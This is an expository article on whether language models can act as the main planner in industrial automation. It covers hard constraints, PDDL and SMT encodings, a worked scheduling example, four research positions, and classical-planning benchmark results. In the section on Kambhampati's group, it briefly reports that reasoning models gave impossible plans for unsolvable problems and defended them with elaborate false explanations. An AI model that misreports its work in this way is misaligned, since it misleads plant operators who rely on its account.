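# Why language models fall short as the main planner in industrial automation

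## What an industrial plan must satisfy

Industrial automation uses machines, sensors and control software to run factories and process plants with little manual work. A person or program must first plan which operations to carry out, in what order, on which equipment and at what time. Engineers have traditionally done this by hand or with a solver, which is software that searches systematically for a solution to a formally stated problem and can often prove that a solution is optimal or that none exists. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models, which generate text piece by piece from statistical patterns in their training data, to write plans. Whether a language model can be a plant's main planner depends first on what the plant requires of a plan. These requirements are unusually strict because one broken rule can make a plan worthless, even if its other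 steps are sensible.

A plan is a sequence of actions that takes a system from its present state to a goal. A schedule is a plan that also fixes start times and assigns machines or other resources. *A Research Agenda for AI Planning* (Köcher, Heesch and colleagues, 2021) divides the work in a flexible factory into three stages. Engineers first build a model of the products, processes and machines. A planning algorithm then determines every process step between the raw material and the finished product, including the dimensions of intermediate products and settings such as transport speed. Finally, a scheduling algorithm assigns each step a machine, a start time and an end time.

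Choosing the steps and scheduling them can't always be done separately. A sequence of steps can look correct and still have no valid schedule, for instance when a part must reach an oven within minutes but another part is occupying it. Temporal planning therefore handles both together. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (Micheli, Scala and Valentini, 2026) describes it as planning with actions that take time, where some conditions must hold when an action starts, others when it ends and others throughout.

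An industrial plan must satisfy every hard constraint, meaning a rule that makes the whole plan invalid if it is broken even once. Neglecting a preference, such as low energy cost, only makes the plan worse. A plan that satisfies every hard constraint is feasible, and a method's feasibility rate is the share of its attempts that produce a feasible plan. The number of hard constraints grows quickly. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and To Van, 2026) solves problems with up to ten jobs and four machines. Even in this small workshop, there are 30 rules on the order of operations, 180 rules that keep two operations off the same machine at the same time, and a limit on electrical power at every instant.

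### Four kinds of hard constraint

Logical constraints concern what must be true or false when an action starts. Nabizada, Wirt and colleagues (2026), in *From Capability Models to Automated Planning*, modelled a training factory with 30 conveyor segments, seven stations and four carriers. A carrier there can move from one segment to the next only if it is on the source segment and the destination is unoccupied. This one rule has large effects. Shipping a single thermometer takes at least 35 steps in the full layout and at least 65 if the engineers remove the two inner conveyor paths, although the product travels the same outer ring in both cases. The additional steps all go into moving idle carriers out of its way. An interlock, a device or control rule that blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds, is also a logical constraint from the planner's side: if a press cannot close while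 its guard is open, a plan that closes it in that state stops there. (Safety standards often require the interlock itself to work independently of any plan.)

Temporal constraints set deadlines, minimum waits and maximum waits. *SLAB* (2026), a paper on factories that build room-sized modules for buildings, includes minimum waits for concrete to cure and for paint to dry between coats, during which the next operation on that module cannot start. Maximum waits occur in chip factories, where, as Kalir and Mönch explain, process engineers require wafers to start the next operation within a given window because the surface otherwise oxidises or picks up contamination. *ReflecSched* (2025) describes chambers in chip-making equipment from which a robot must take the wafer as soon as processing ends. The review *Energy Efficient Manufacturing Scheduling* (2023) lists a "no-wait" constraint, with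 a waiting time of exactly zero, as essential for process industries.

When there is a maximum wait between operations, starting an operation early can be a mistake, because the time limit for the next operation starts running too soon. With only minimum waits, starting as early as possible does not harm the operation's own job. Chen, Qiao and colleagues study a part of the chip factory where this problem is acute. Its tools process several lots of wafers as one batch, and each lot has its own time limits between operations, so time spent waiting for a batch to fill counts against the lot's limit.

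Resource constraints arise because operations share machines, workers, energy and storage space. The most common constraint is that a machine handles one part at a time. Buffers also matter. In the *SLAB* factories, a module that is curing or drying leaves its station and waits in a buffer area while the station serves other modules. A model that added the drying time to the processing time would block the station for no reason.

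It is harder to see whether a plan stays within its electricity limit. Nguyen and colleagues give a small example with two jobs, two machines and a supply limit that changes over time. One machine becomes free at time 89, but its next operation draws 47 kW when it starts. The limit has just fallen to 5 kW and then rises only to 15 kW, so the machine stands idle until time 133, when the limit reaches 56 kW. The other job must wait even longer, until the first operation has dropped from its starting peak to its normal draw. A planner that checks only whether machines are free would miss these delays. Checking total consumption doesn't help either, because a schedule that uses little energy overall can still exceed the limit for a moment.

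Numerical constraints restrict the value of a quantity, such as a depth, a temperature or a tolerance. In a test reported in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026), a request called for a depth of 2 mm, but the drilling module accepted only 5 to 10 mm. Reordering the steps or waiting longer can't resolve such a conflict, so someone has to change the request or the equipment. Harder cases link several quantities, as in a chemical process mentioned in the research agenda by Köcher and colleagues, where the product's viscosity depends on the temperature over time.

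An ordinary operation can involve all four kinds of constraint. For example, a part can enter a curing oven only after it has been glued, within a certain time of gluing, when the oven and enough power are available, and when the temperature is right.

### Sound, complete and optimal

A planning method is sound if it never outputs an invalid plan, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* reports proofs of both properties for one planner. It defines soundness to mean that executing any plan the planner returns, from any situation that meets the starting conditions, ends in a state where the goal is true. Neither property is very useful alone, since a program that always returns "no plan found" is sound, and one that prints every possible sequence of steps is complete in a sense but leaves the user to find the valid plans.

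Soundness and completeness are both relative to the planning model. If the engineers forgot to enter a maintenance shutdown, a sound planner can schedule work during it, and the proof of soundness remains correct. The guarantees can also have further conditions. Micheli and colleagues prove that their translation of timed planning problems into another notation is sound and complete, but completeness requires a sufficiently small time step. If the step is too coarse, the planner may miss a valid plan.

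A plan may also have to be optimal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs and a plan is optimal if no other solution has a lower cost. In scheduling, the cost is often the makespan, the time from the start of the first operation to the end of the last. Many users accept a plan that isn't optimal. Satisficing planners look for any valid plan quickly, while optimal planners guarantee the best one but take longer. Nabizada and colleagues used an optimal planner on their four conveyor layouts, and the search took 6.8 to 219 seconds for one product in a laboratory-sized factory.

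One of the two methods of Nguyen and colleagues can prove that a schedule is optimal. The solver finds a valid schedule, then repeatedly searches for one at least one time unit shorter than the last. When it proves that no shorter schedule exists, the last one found is optimal. This method found and proved optimal schedules for all 35 of their benchmark problems. An older search heuristic had reached the best makespan on 24 of them, but it could not identify which 24.

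### How PDDL and SMT state the rules

A solver needs the rules in a formal notation. For planning, the standard is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998 and which Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, extended to numbers and time. A PDDL problem has two parts. The domain describes the possible actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal, so that engineers can reuse one domain for many orders. Each action has parameters, preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. In simplified form, the conveyor rule from above looks like this:

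```
(:action move
  :parameters (?c - carrier ?from ?to - belt)
  :precondition (and (on ?c ?from)
                     (connected ?from ?to)
                     (not (occupied ?to)))
  :effect (and (on ?c ?to) (not (on ?c ?from))
               (occupied ?to) (not (occupied ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders that the planner fills with actual carriers and belts. A sequence of such moves is valid if every precondition is true when its action starts and the goal is true at the end. For actions with durations, Micheli and colleagues define a timed plan as a set of triples (start time, action, duration). To be valid, a timed plan must also keep any condition required for the whole length of an action true throughout, and no action may change something at the same instant that another action reads or writes it.

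PDDL suits logical constraints best. The version by Fox and Long can express the rule that one jug may be emptied into another only if there is room, and the same rule applies to two tanks in a process plant. But its actions cannot take arbitrary numbers as parameters. Many planners list all possible actions before they start to search, which works only if the list is finite. A modeller therefore cannot express the action "drill this part to any depth between 5 and 10 mm" without enumerating the depths. In their research agenda, Köcher and colleagues pointed to such limits and judged PDDL not expressive enough for real production systems. The conveyor study, from the same university in Hamburg, generates working PDDL from factory models, but only for logical conditions, and leaves durations and numerical values to future work.

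A plain satisfiability solver decides whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver also accepts formulas whose basic statements are inequalities between numbers. The overview article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories: Introduction and Applications* introduces the idea with a scheduling problem. If task 1 starts at t₁ and lasts d₁, the rule that task 2 must follow it is t₂ ≥ t₁ + d₁. If the two tasks merely share a machine, either may go first, and the rule becomes either t₂ ≥ t₁ + d₁ or t₁ ≥ t₂ + d₂.

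The solver has a logical part and an arithmetic part. The logical part treats each inequality as a statement that is true or false and picks a combination that satisfies every "or". The arithmetic part then tests whether the chosen inequalities can all hold together. If they cannot, it finds a conflicting group and adds a rule that excludes it, and the logical part picks another combination. Because there are finitely many inequalities, the process ends with either a set of start times or a proof that none exists.

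*Automated Process Planning Based on a Semantic Capability Model and SMT* (Köcher, Vieira da Silva and Fay, 2023) applies the method to planning itself. The encoding covers a fixed number of time points and, for each one, has a true-or-false variable for every machine function and variables for the properties of the parts. A requirement such as a maximum hole diameter of 50 mm becomes one more inequality, and the solver chooses the parameter values together with the steps. If no plan of that length exists, the solver can return the conflicting constraints, which is how the 2 mm depth in the Hamburg test was found. A longer plan may still exist.

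### Two parts, three stations

A small example shows how the rules interact. Parts A and B each pass through a drill, a glue station and an oven. Part A needs 4, 3 and 10 minutes at these stations, and part B needs 5, 2 and 8. Each station holds one part at a time. Curing in the oven must start within 3 minutes of the end of gluing. The drill draws 6 kW, the glue station 2 kW and the oven 9 kW, and the plant may never draw more than 14 kW.

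The power cap means only that the drill and the oven may never run at the same time. Together they draw 15 kW, which exceeds the cap. The drill and glue station together draw 8 kW, and the glue station and oven draw 11 kW, so both of those pairs are allowed.

Let d, g and o be the minutes at which drilling, gluing and curing start, with the part as a second letter, so that oB is the start of part B in the oven. All start times are at least 0. The rules are then:

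| Rule | Inequalities |
|---|---|
| Order, part A | gA ≥ dA + 4 and oA ≥ gA + 3 |
| Order, part B | gB ≥ dB + 5 and oB ≥ gB + 2 |
| Maximum wait | oA ≤ gA + 6 and oB ≤ gB + 5 |
| One part in the drill | dB ≥ dA + 4 or dA ≥ dB + 5 |
| One part at the glue station | gB ≥ gA + 3 or gA ≥ gB + 2 |
| One part in the oven | oB ≥ oA + 10 or oA ≥ oB + 8 |
| Power, A in the oven and B in the drill | oA ≥ dB + 5 or dB ≥ oA + 10 |
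| Power, B in the oven and A in the drill | oB ≥ dA + 4 or dA ≥ oB + 8 |

In the row for the maximum wait, the 6 is the 3-minute gluing time plus the 3 minutes allowed, and the 5 is the 2-minute gluing time plus the same 3 minutes. The makespan is the larger of oA + 10 and oB + 8.

An obvious way to build a schedule is to take A first and start every operation as soon as its part and station are free. The table below compares this schedule with one that obeys all the rules.

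| | Earliest start | Best valid schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A: drill, glue, oven | 0–4, 4–7, 7–17 | 0–4, 4–7, 9–19 |
| B: drill, glue, oven | 4–9, 9–11, 17–25 | 4–9, 17–19, 19–27 |
| Highest power draw | 15 kW | 11 kW |
| Longest wait before the oven | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Makespan | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |

The earliest-start schedule breaks two rules. From minute 7 to minute 9, part A is in the oven while part B is still in the drill, so the plant draws 15 kW, which is over the power limit. In the inequalities, oA is 7 but must be at least dB + 5, which is 9. Part B then leaves the glue station at minute 11 and waits 6 minutes for the oven, twice the limit. Gluing B from 15 to 17 instead of 9 to 11 removes the wait, and the schedule still ends at 25. Fixing the power fault makes the schedule longer. Holding A for two minutes in front of the empty oven adds less time than delaying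 B's drilling until A has left the oven. With that delay, B drills from 17 to 22, is in the glue station until 24 and leaves the oven at 32.

No valid schedule ends before minute 27. The two drilling operations cannot overlap because there is only one drill, and the two curing operations cannot overlap because there is only one oven. The power cap prevents drilling and curing from overlapping. These four operations must therefore run one after another, and together they last 4 + 5 + 10 + 8 = 27 minutes. The schedule in the right-hand column runs them without a gap, so it is optimal. A schedule that drills and cures B first can also finish at minute 27.

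An SMT solver reaches the same result by tightening the time limit. Once it has a schedule of 27 minutes, it requires both parts to finish by minute 26 and goes through the five "or" rules. If it tries drilling A before B, drilling B before curing A, and curing A before B, the inequalities make dB at least 4, oA at least 9, oB at least 19, and the end at least 27, which contradicts the limit of 26. Every other consistent order of the four operations gives the same end time or a later one. The solver therefore reports that no such schedule exists, so 27 minutes is the shortest possible time.

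Judged by makespan alone, the invalid schedule is better than the valid one, at 25 minutes instead of 27. If only the order and station rules applied, 25 minutes would be the minimum, because no part could reach the oven before minute 7 and the oven has 18 minutes of work. Dropping a constraint can never lengthen the best possible makespan and often shortens it, so a method that overlooks a rule tends to produce a shorter makespan than one that obeys it.

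Published schedules have broken their constraints even when no language model was involved. In 2017, Kemmoe, Lamy and Tchernev published schedules produced by a conventional search heuristic. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the schedules' power draw and found that nine exceeded the power limit. Seven of those nine had makespans below the proven optimum. One had a published makespan of 374, although the true minimum was 423, and it drew 76 units of power at time 227, when the limit was 53. The data files may be partly responsible, because the files for all nine problems include an entry for a fifth machine that the four-machine workshop does not have, and the 2017 team may have read them differently. Nguyen and colleagues excluded the inconsistent values when they counted which method had found the best schedules.

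## Four views on the role of the language model

Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the schedules to find those that exceeded the power limit. All the researchers in this section agree that a plan needs this kind of check, but they disagree about how much of the planning a language model should do first. Their positions are easy to confuse because they share many premises. In direct generation, the model writes the plan or schedule itself, without a solver. Most people mean this when they ask whether a language model can plan, but only one of the four positions below is mainly about it.

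### The planner computes and the model explains

Vieira da Silva and colleagues, at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, address two difficulties with solvers. Someone has to write the planning problem in a formal notation, and if no plan exists, the solver returns a set of conflicting constraints that few plant operators could interpret. The group had already reduced the writing with software that generates the SMT problem from a description of what each machine can do. They use the language model as an interface to the solver. It matches a request in ordinary language to a machine function, puts the solver's result into words and, when there is no plan, suggests a change to the description of the plant.

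This is a form of solver-backed planning, in which the model helps to state the problem formally and a solver computes the plan. The group keeps the model out of the computation for two main reasons. First, the model may hallucinate, or produce something plausible that does not exist, such as a machine the plant doesn't have. Second, a plant can't rely on the model to satisfy hard constraints every time. In the earlier example, a planner that only usually kept the drill and the oven from running together would be of little use.

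Vieira da Silva and colleagues apply the same standard to other systems. One lets a model propose intermediate goals and deals with failures as they occur, which they say shifts the effort into costly repairs during execution. Another adds a systematic search over the model's suggestions, but it was tested on tasks such as online shopping, which have nothing like a factory's limits on time and resources. The group also criticizes earlier solver-backed systems, which mostly assume a fixed set of actions and offer little help when a request has no solution.

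Even in its narrower role, the model may change the description of the plant only after a person approves. The group considered a freer design, in which several model-based agents choose which of the others to call. It rejected this design because nobody could predict whether the process would reach the approval step before changing the plant description.

The group concedes that it tested only one laboratory system and that no real non-expert users took part. In one test, the model sometimes proposed a repair that was formally consistent but led the solver to drop the transport step the user had asked for. The group's case is also limited because it did not test a language model as a planner. It cites a 2023 paper and a 2025 survey for the weaknesses it lists, and its own assistant runs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were old models by 2026. Its argument is therefore stronger on guarantees,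 which a better model does not provide, than on how often current models fail.

### Frontier models can now plan

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) dispute the factual premise that language models plan poorly. Several influential studies had concluded that language models cannot reliably solve even simple planning tasks, but Corrêa and his co-authors argue that this is no longer true of the newest models. They specialise in conventional planning, and two of them helped to write one of the planners that the best model outperformed, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

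They designed their test to answer the usual objections. They generated new tasks because a model might have seen existing ones during training. To rule out generous grading, they counted only plans that passed VAL, a sound plan validator. To avoid too easy a comparison, they included winners of the most recent International Planning Competition. They also ran every task with all names replaced by random strings, because a model might rely on familiar words like "truck" and "load" instead of the rules. This renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner. The best model solved slightly more tasks than the best planner when the names were normal and slightly fewer when they were random.

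They also stress how quickly models have improved, since an early model solved nothing in the same test. They think the question of whether language models can plan is nearly settled, and that researchers should now ask what to build with models that can.

Their concessions matter a great deal for industry. They state that planning with a language model is neither sound nor complete. Their results contain only valid plans because VAL discarded the rest, so the soundness comes from VAL rather than the model. A conventional planner often needs only seconds on one processor core, whereas the models run on clusters of graphics processors and use orders of magnitude more energy. The three researchers call this difference decisive for any practical planning application.

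They also tested only satisficing planning and describe optimal, temporal and numeric planning as open challenges. Much of the planning a factory needs falls into these three categories. Every rule in the example with the drill, the glue station and the oven is an inequality between start times, but the tasks they tested have no start times.

Corrêa and colleagues consider it promising to combine language models' ability to handle ordinary language, incomplete descriptions and unfamiliar problems with the guarantees of classical planners. They mention manufacturing only as one of many fields with planning problems, and they do not recommend that plants use language models as planners. Their position is closer to the Hamburg position than the title of their paper suggests.

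### The model proposes and other software checks

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither produce reliable plans nor reliably check them. In the generate-and-check method they propose, the model still writes the plan, a checker tests it against the stated constraints, and any violations go back to the model for another attempt.

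A system of this kind can use several checkers, for instance for the order of steps, timing and resources. Separate critics, which can be language models, may judge style. The system returns a plan only after every checker of hard constraints has accepted it, so the system is sound if those checkers are. Its completeness depends on the model that proposes plans, because the checkers can't accept a valid plan that the model never proposes.

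They prefer this to a solver partly because a solver works only on problems that its notation can express, as with the PDDL actions that cannot take an arbitrary drilling depth. A checker only has to judge one finished plan, which is easier, and even a simulator can do it. Checkers are also easier to combine. A plant could add a test for peak power without finding one solver that handles power, curing times and carrier movements together. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to space mission planning, where different specialists and programs each review a candidate plan and can at best report no objection.

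Other researchers often cite this work in support of leaving planning to formal planners. The work supports their premise that language models cannot plan by themselves, but not their conclusion. Kambhampati's group explicitly criticises systems that use a model only to translate problems for a solver, calling this a severely limited role. Such systems make little use of the model's extensive approximate knowledge of which steps a task usually needs.

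The two positions overlap. Kambhampati's group also recommends that experts use a model to draft a formal description of the actions in a field, correct the draft and give it to a formal planning system. The group concedes that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle, and that writing a checker or simulator may take substantial work.

The group has since revised its view of what the models can do. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long intermediate text before they answer. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, accept that these models do clearly better on simple planning problems, and describe them as generators whose guesses are correct more often. But when a problem had no solution, the models still produced impossible plans and defended them with elaborate false explanations, which a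 plant operator could easily believe.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, adds that a fair comparison must weigh accuracy, cost and guarantees. An ordinary model with a checker may match a reasoning model working alone and cost much less. This position therefore does not depend on models staying weak. If Corrêa and colleagues are right about the newest models, the loop between model and checker should need fewer rounds.

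Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, make a similar case for chemical process plants. Skilled operators are becoming scarce, and they get little practice with the faults that need them most because those faults are rare. When such a fault occurs, they have to decide under time pressure while alarms flood the control room. Vyas and Mercangöz argue that conventional control logic adapts poorly to unanticipated situations, whereas a language model can at least suggest a way back to normal operation. In their design, a digital twin, a simulation of the plant, runs each suggestion. A validator then checks the result against the plant's limits, and another component turns any violation into a new prompt. If no suggestion passes within the allowed number of attempts, control passes to a cautious standard policy or a human operator.

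A plant needs that last provision so that it is prepared for a failure to find a plan, but neither experiment included it. When the attempts ran out, one system kept the last path it had proposed, and the other applied the best heater setting it had found.

Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that they worked with small laboratory heaters and abstract diagrams of plant states not derived from real alarm sequences or interlock events. Conventional controllers remain better for fast control loops. They also see problems with running models on a supplier's servers, because response times vary and some plants must keep their data in-house and be able to audit every decision. They suggest that language models should start as advisers without direct control, and that later use would have to meet industrial standards for functional safety.

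### The model writes the solver

In the fourth view, the language model writes an agent-written solver, a program that computes the schedule. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, use a model as a coding agent, which writes, runs and corrects programs over a long session. Their premise is that a schedule is easy to check but a good one is hard to find. The model can therefore experiment freely with methods, as long as a reliable program tests the final schedules.

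Albrecht and his co-authors distinguish between an agent that has to deliver one schedule and an agent that has to deliver a reusable program. In the first case the agent may write code and throw it away, but a new order needs a new session, and the quality varies considerably from session to session. A reusable program needs only computing time to produce a new schedule. An expert can read, test and change the program, and it can reproduce the same schedule when run with the same random seed. Albrecht and his co-authors point out that a reusable program suits a plant that solves the same type of problem every day with different data.

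They attribute the good results to specialisation. A commercial solver has to work reasonably well on every problem, while an agent can study one family of problems and write a method that exploits its structure. On several families of large benchmark problems, the agent-written programs produced better schedules than commercial solvers with the same computing budget. The agents used only open-source tools and their own code.

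Albrecht and colleagues did not trust the agents to verify their own work, so they used separate checkers that share no code with the solvers. They tested the checkers on deliberately corrupted schedules, and the checkers rejected all of them. This is stricter than the checking in many studies of conventional scheduling methods.

They list several limits, including that they tested models from only one supplier, Anthropic. The conclusions may not carry over to real factories, because the benchmark problems may have a regular structure that factories lack, and industrial problems often include additional constraints. Specialisation can also hurt performance on other problems. One program did well when transport vehicles were the bottleneck but worse when the machines were. An agent-written search program may also find an excellent schedule without proving that no better one exists. When the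 agents matched the best possible makespan for a workshop problem, the proof that it was optimal depended on a lower bound that was already known.

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) takes the idea further. The model writes a planning program for a whole class of problems, together with a proof that the program is correct on every valid problem in that class. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies the proof, so an engineer would not have to trust the model or a set of test cases. However, the guarantee applies to classical planning, so it covers logical conditions like those in the conveyor example.

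Vieira da Silva and colleagues had considered an early version of this approach, in which GPT-4 wrote planning programs in Python. They objected that the problems were simple and that the method depended on meaningful names for actions and objects. Corrêa and colleagues' results with random names weaken the second objection for newer models, although the models they tested wrote plans rather than programs.

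### What the four have in common

None of the four groups proposes running a language model's plan in a factory unchecked. In all four positions, the final decision depends on a solver, a checker or a simulator, and even the most optimistic group discarded every plan that its validator rejected.

They also agree that language models have abilities that solvers lack, mainly working from ordinary language and incomplete descriptions. All four approaches need a correct statement of the plant's rules because, like a sound planner, a checker or an agent-written program can't account for a missing rule.

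### Where they part

The first disagreement is about how often language models fail when they generate plans directly. Kambhampati's group reported very poor results in 2024, and Corrêa and colleagues later reported strong ones. Both reports can be accurate because the two groups tested different generations of models. Whether the later success extends to schedules with deadlines, shared power and numerical limits is a harder question, because success on logical conditions alone does not settle it.

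A second question is whether the cause of the failures is permanent. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that a language model performs "approximate retrieval", assembling an answer from patterns in its training data, usually without carrying out a procedure. If so, failures should persist on problems that are larger or more unusual than those in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who attributes a well-known set of negative results from Apple researchers to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and maintains that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem. The exchange was about reasoning in general, not factories. For a plant, the answer determines whether the safeguards around a model are temporary or a lasting part of the design.

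Proponents of these views also disagree on whether checking is enough. Kambhampati's group considers a sound checker sufficient to establish whether a plan is valid. Vieira da Silva and colleagues are less satisfied with systems in which the model remains the main source of solutions and the solver only verifies and repairs them, partly because these systems do not help a user whose request has no solution. A checker can reject every plan the model proposes without showing that no valid plan exists, which a solver can often prove.

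The choice of checker also matters. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a language model used as the checker gives no formal guarantee of soundness, since a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify the plan when asked to criticise it. In practice, the line between checking by a language model and checking by a program is not always clear. In the heater experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, a language model calls the program that tests the power limits and then passes on the answer.

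A sound solver cannot return a plan that breaks the rules it received, but a language model that translates a request or repairs a plant description can give it the wrong rules, as happened when the Hamburg repair lost the transport step. Kambhampati's group would add that people using a solver may leave out rules that its notation can't express. When an agent writes the solver, the error may be in the program code instead. Engineers can test that code, and an independent checker can catch an invalid schedule, but neither will reveal a missing rule if the checker omits it too.

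Finally, none of the four groups bases its argument on a failure rate that a plant could accept. They compare success rates or insist on guarantees, which are hard to weigh against each other without knowing the consequences of a failure. The kind of failure also matters. A system with a sound checker fails by returning no plan in time, and a plant can prepare for that with a standard procedure or an operator. Without a sound checker, a system can return an invalid plan that looks valid, and the error may only appear when a machine tries to carry it out.

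## Can language models order actions as reliably as planning software?

The failure rate of language models is easiest to measure on plans with only logical constraints. Researchers call this classical planning. Each action has conditions and effects but no duration or quantities, like the conveyor move that requires an empty destination. Planning software has handled such problems for decades, and a validator can check any proposed plan automatically. A model that could not order actions here would be very unlikely to handle plans that also involve curing times and power limits.

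### The first benchmarks

Early claims that language models could plan mostly rested on everyday tasks, where it was hard to tell whether a model was planning or recalling something it had read. To separate the two, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) tests models on tasks from the kinds of domains used in the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs. The best models of the time did poorly. In one domain, Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The PlanBench tasks in this domain involve at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps.

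The first clear progress came in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported a very large improvement on PlanBench, though o1 still fell far short of a full score. The follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found that o1 could solve some versions of the tasks with obscured names, which earlier models had hardly managed. The gains did not hold up on longer problems.

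In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine language models on 93 problems from five domains of past planning competitions. Fast Downward, an open-source classical planner, had up to ten minutes per problem and solved all but two (97.85%). The best models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%, and the weakest solved 5.4%.

Results differed widely between domains. Three of the models solved every problem in the blocks and elevator domains. In a domain about a robot bartender, which has to keep glasses clean and free its hands at the right moments, o1 solved 4 of 14 problems and no other model solved more than one. In a domain about a household robot that tidies up among obstacles, no model solved more than one of 19 problems.

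Goebel and Zips also measured how much of each plan a robot could have carried out before a step broke a rule. The share was 100% for Fast Downward, 73.4% for o1, 51.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking and 13.9% for the weakest model. On the bartender problems, Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking wrote plans of about 100 steps, almost exactly as long as Fast Downward's, but on average a robot could have carried out only the first 21.

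A plan can fail even when nearly all of its steps can be executed. In a satellite domain, an average of 23.1 of the 23.6 steps in the older Claude Sonnet 3.5's plans could be executed, yet 11 of its 20 plans failed to reach the goal. o1's share of executable steps is also somewhat inflated, because o1 sometimes concluded that a problem had no solution and returned no plan, which shortened its average plan.

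### 360 new tasks

Later models have overtaken these scores on much harder problems. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition. Their largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. A configuration of Fast Downward based on the planner LAMA solved nearly everything in Vienna, but LAMA solved only 204 of the 360 new tasks, even with 30 minutes for each. Two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, solved 227 and 234.

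The prompt gave each model the domain and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157. GPT-4.1, from an earlier generation, solved 20. The table gives the results by domain, ordered by Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu. The columns marked "renamed" show results from the run with random names.

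| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Transport: vehicles deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
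| Sokoban: push boxes to set positions | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Miconic: an elevator carries passengers | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: vehicles collect samples and images | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu is 11 tasks, or three percentage points. Gemini attempted each task only once, so another run could shrink or reverse the lead. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks after the renaming, although the tasks were otherwise identical, which suggests how much such counts can vary. The lead also comes entirely from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. In the other domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 of 270 tasks and Gemini solved 156.

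Picking the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. Using Gemini for the first four domains in the table and the best planner for the other four would have solved 282. Both figures rely on hindsight, but the second suggests that Gemini and the planners fail on different problems.

The two systems also fail in different ways. Scorpion Maidu left 126 tasks unsolved because it found no plan within its time and memory limits, and a user would know it had failed. Gemini left 115 unsolved, and an unknown share of those failures were invalid plans that the validator VAL rejected. The score counts only valid plans, so an invalid plan and an empty answer score the same. A method also gets no credit for correctly reporting that no plan exists.

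### What separates the domains

Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Childsnack, a plan makes a sandwich, carries it to a table and serves it, once for each child. The main mistake to avoid is using up the allergy-safe ingredients on children who don't need them. In Spanner, the agent can't turn back as it walks toward a gate, and each spanner tightens only one nut, so picking up every spanner on the way solves a task of any size.

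Spanner is also unusually hard for many planners. To search faster, they often estimate the distance to the goal using a simplified problem where actions never use anything up. One spanner is enough for all the nuts in that problem, so the estimate gives the planner no reason to pick up a second. Part of the models' lead in Spanner therefore comes from a known weakness of planning software.

Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because Miconic is repetitive too. Its elevator can fetch and deliver passengers one at a time. Miconic is Gemini's third-best domain, and Gemini trails there only because the planners solved all 45 tasks. Plan length may play a part. LAMA's longest plans had 1,438 steps in Miconic, 1,194 in Rovers and 860 in Sokoban, but only 252 in Childsnack. However, LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan also had 1,194 steps, and Gemini leads in that domain. GPT-5 also wrote a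 valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

Gemini does badly in absolute terms only in Rovers and Sokoban, where it solves about a third of the tasks. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck, and a plan can become impossible to complete long before any step breaks a rule. In Rovers, several vehicles with different equipment share the work and have to find routes between waypoints. However, Transport also requires finding routes, and Gemini nearly matches the planner there.

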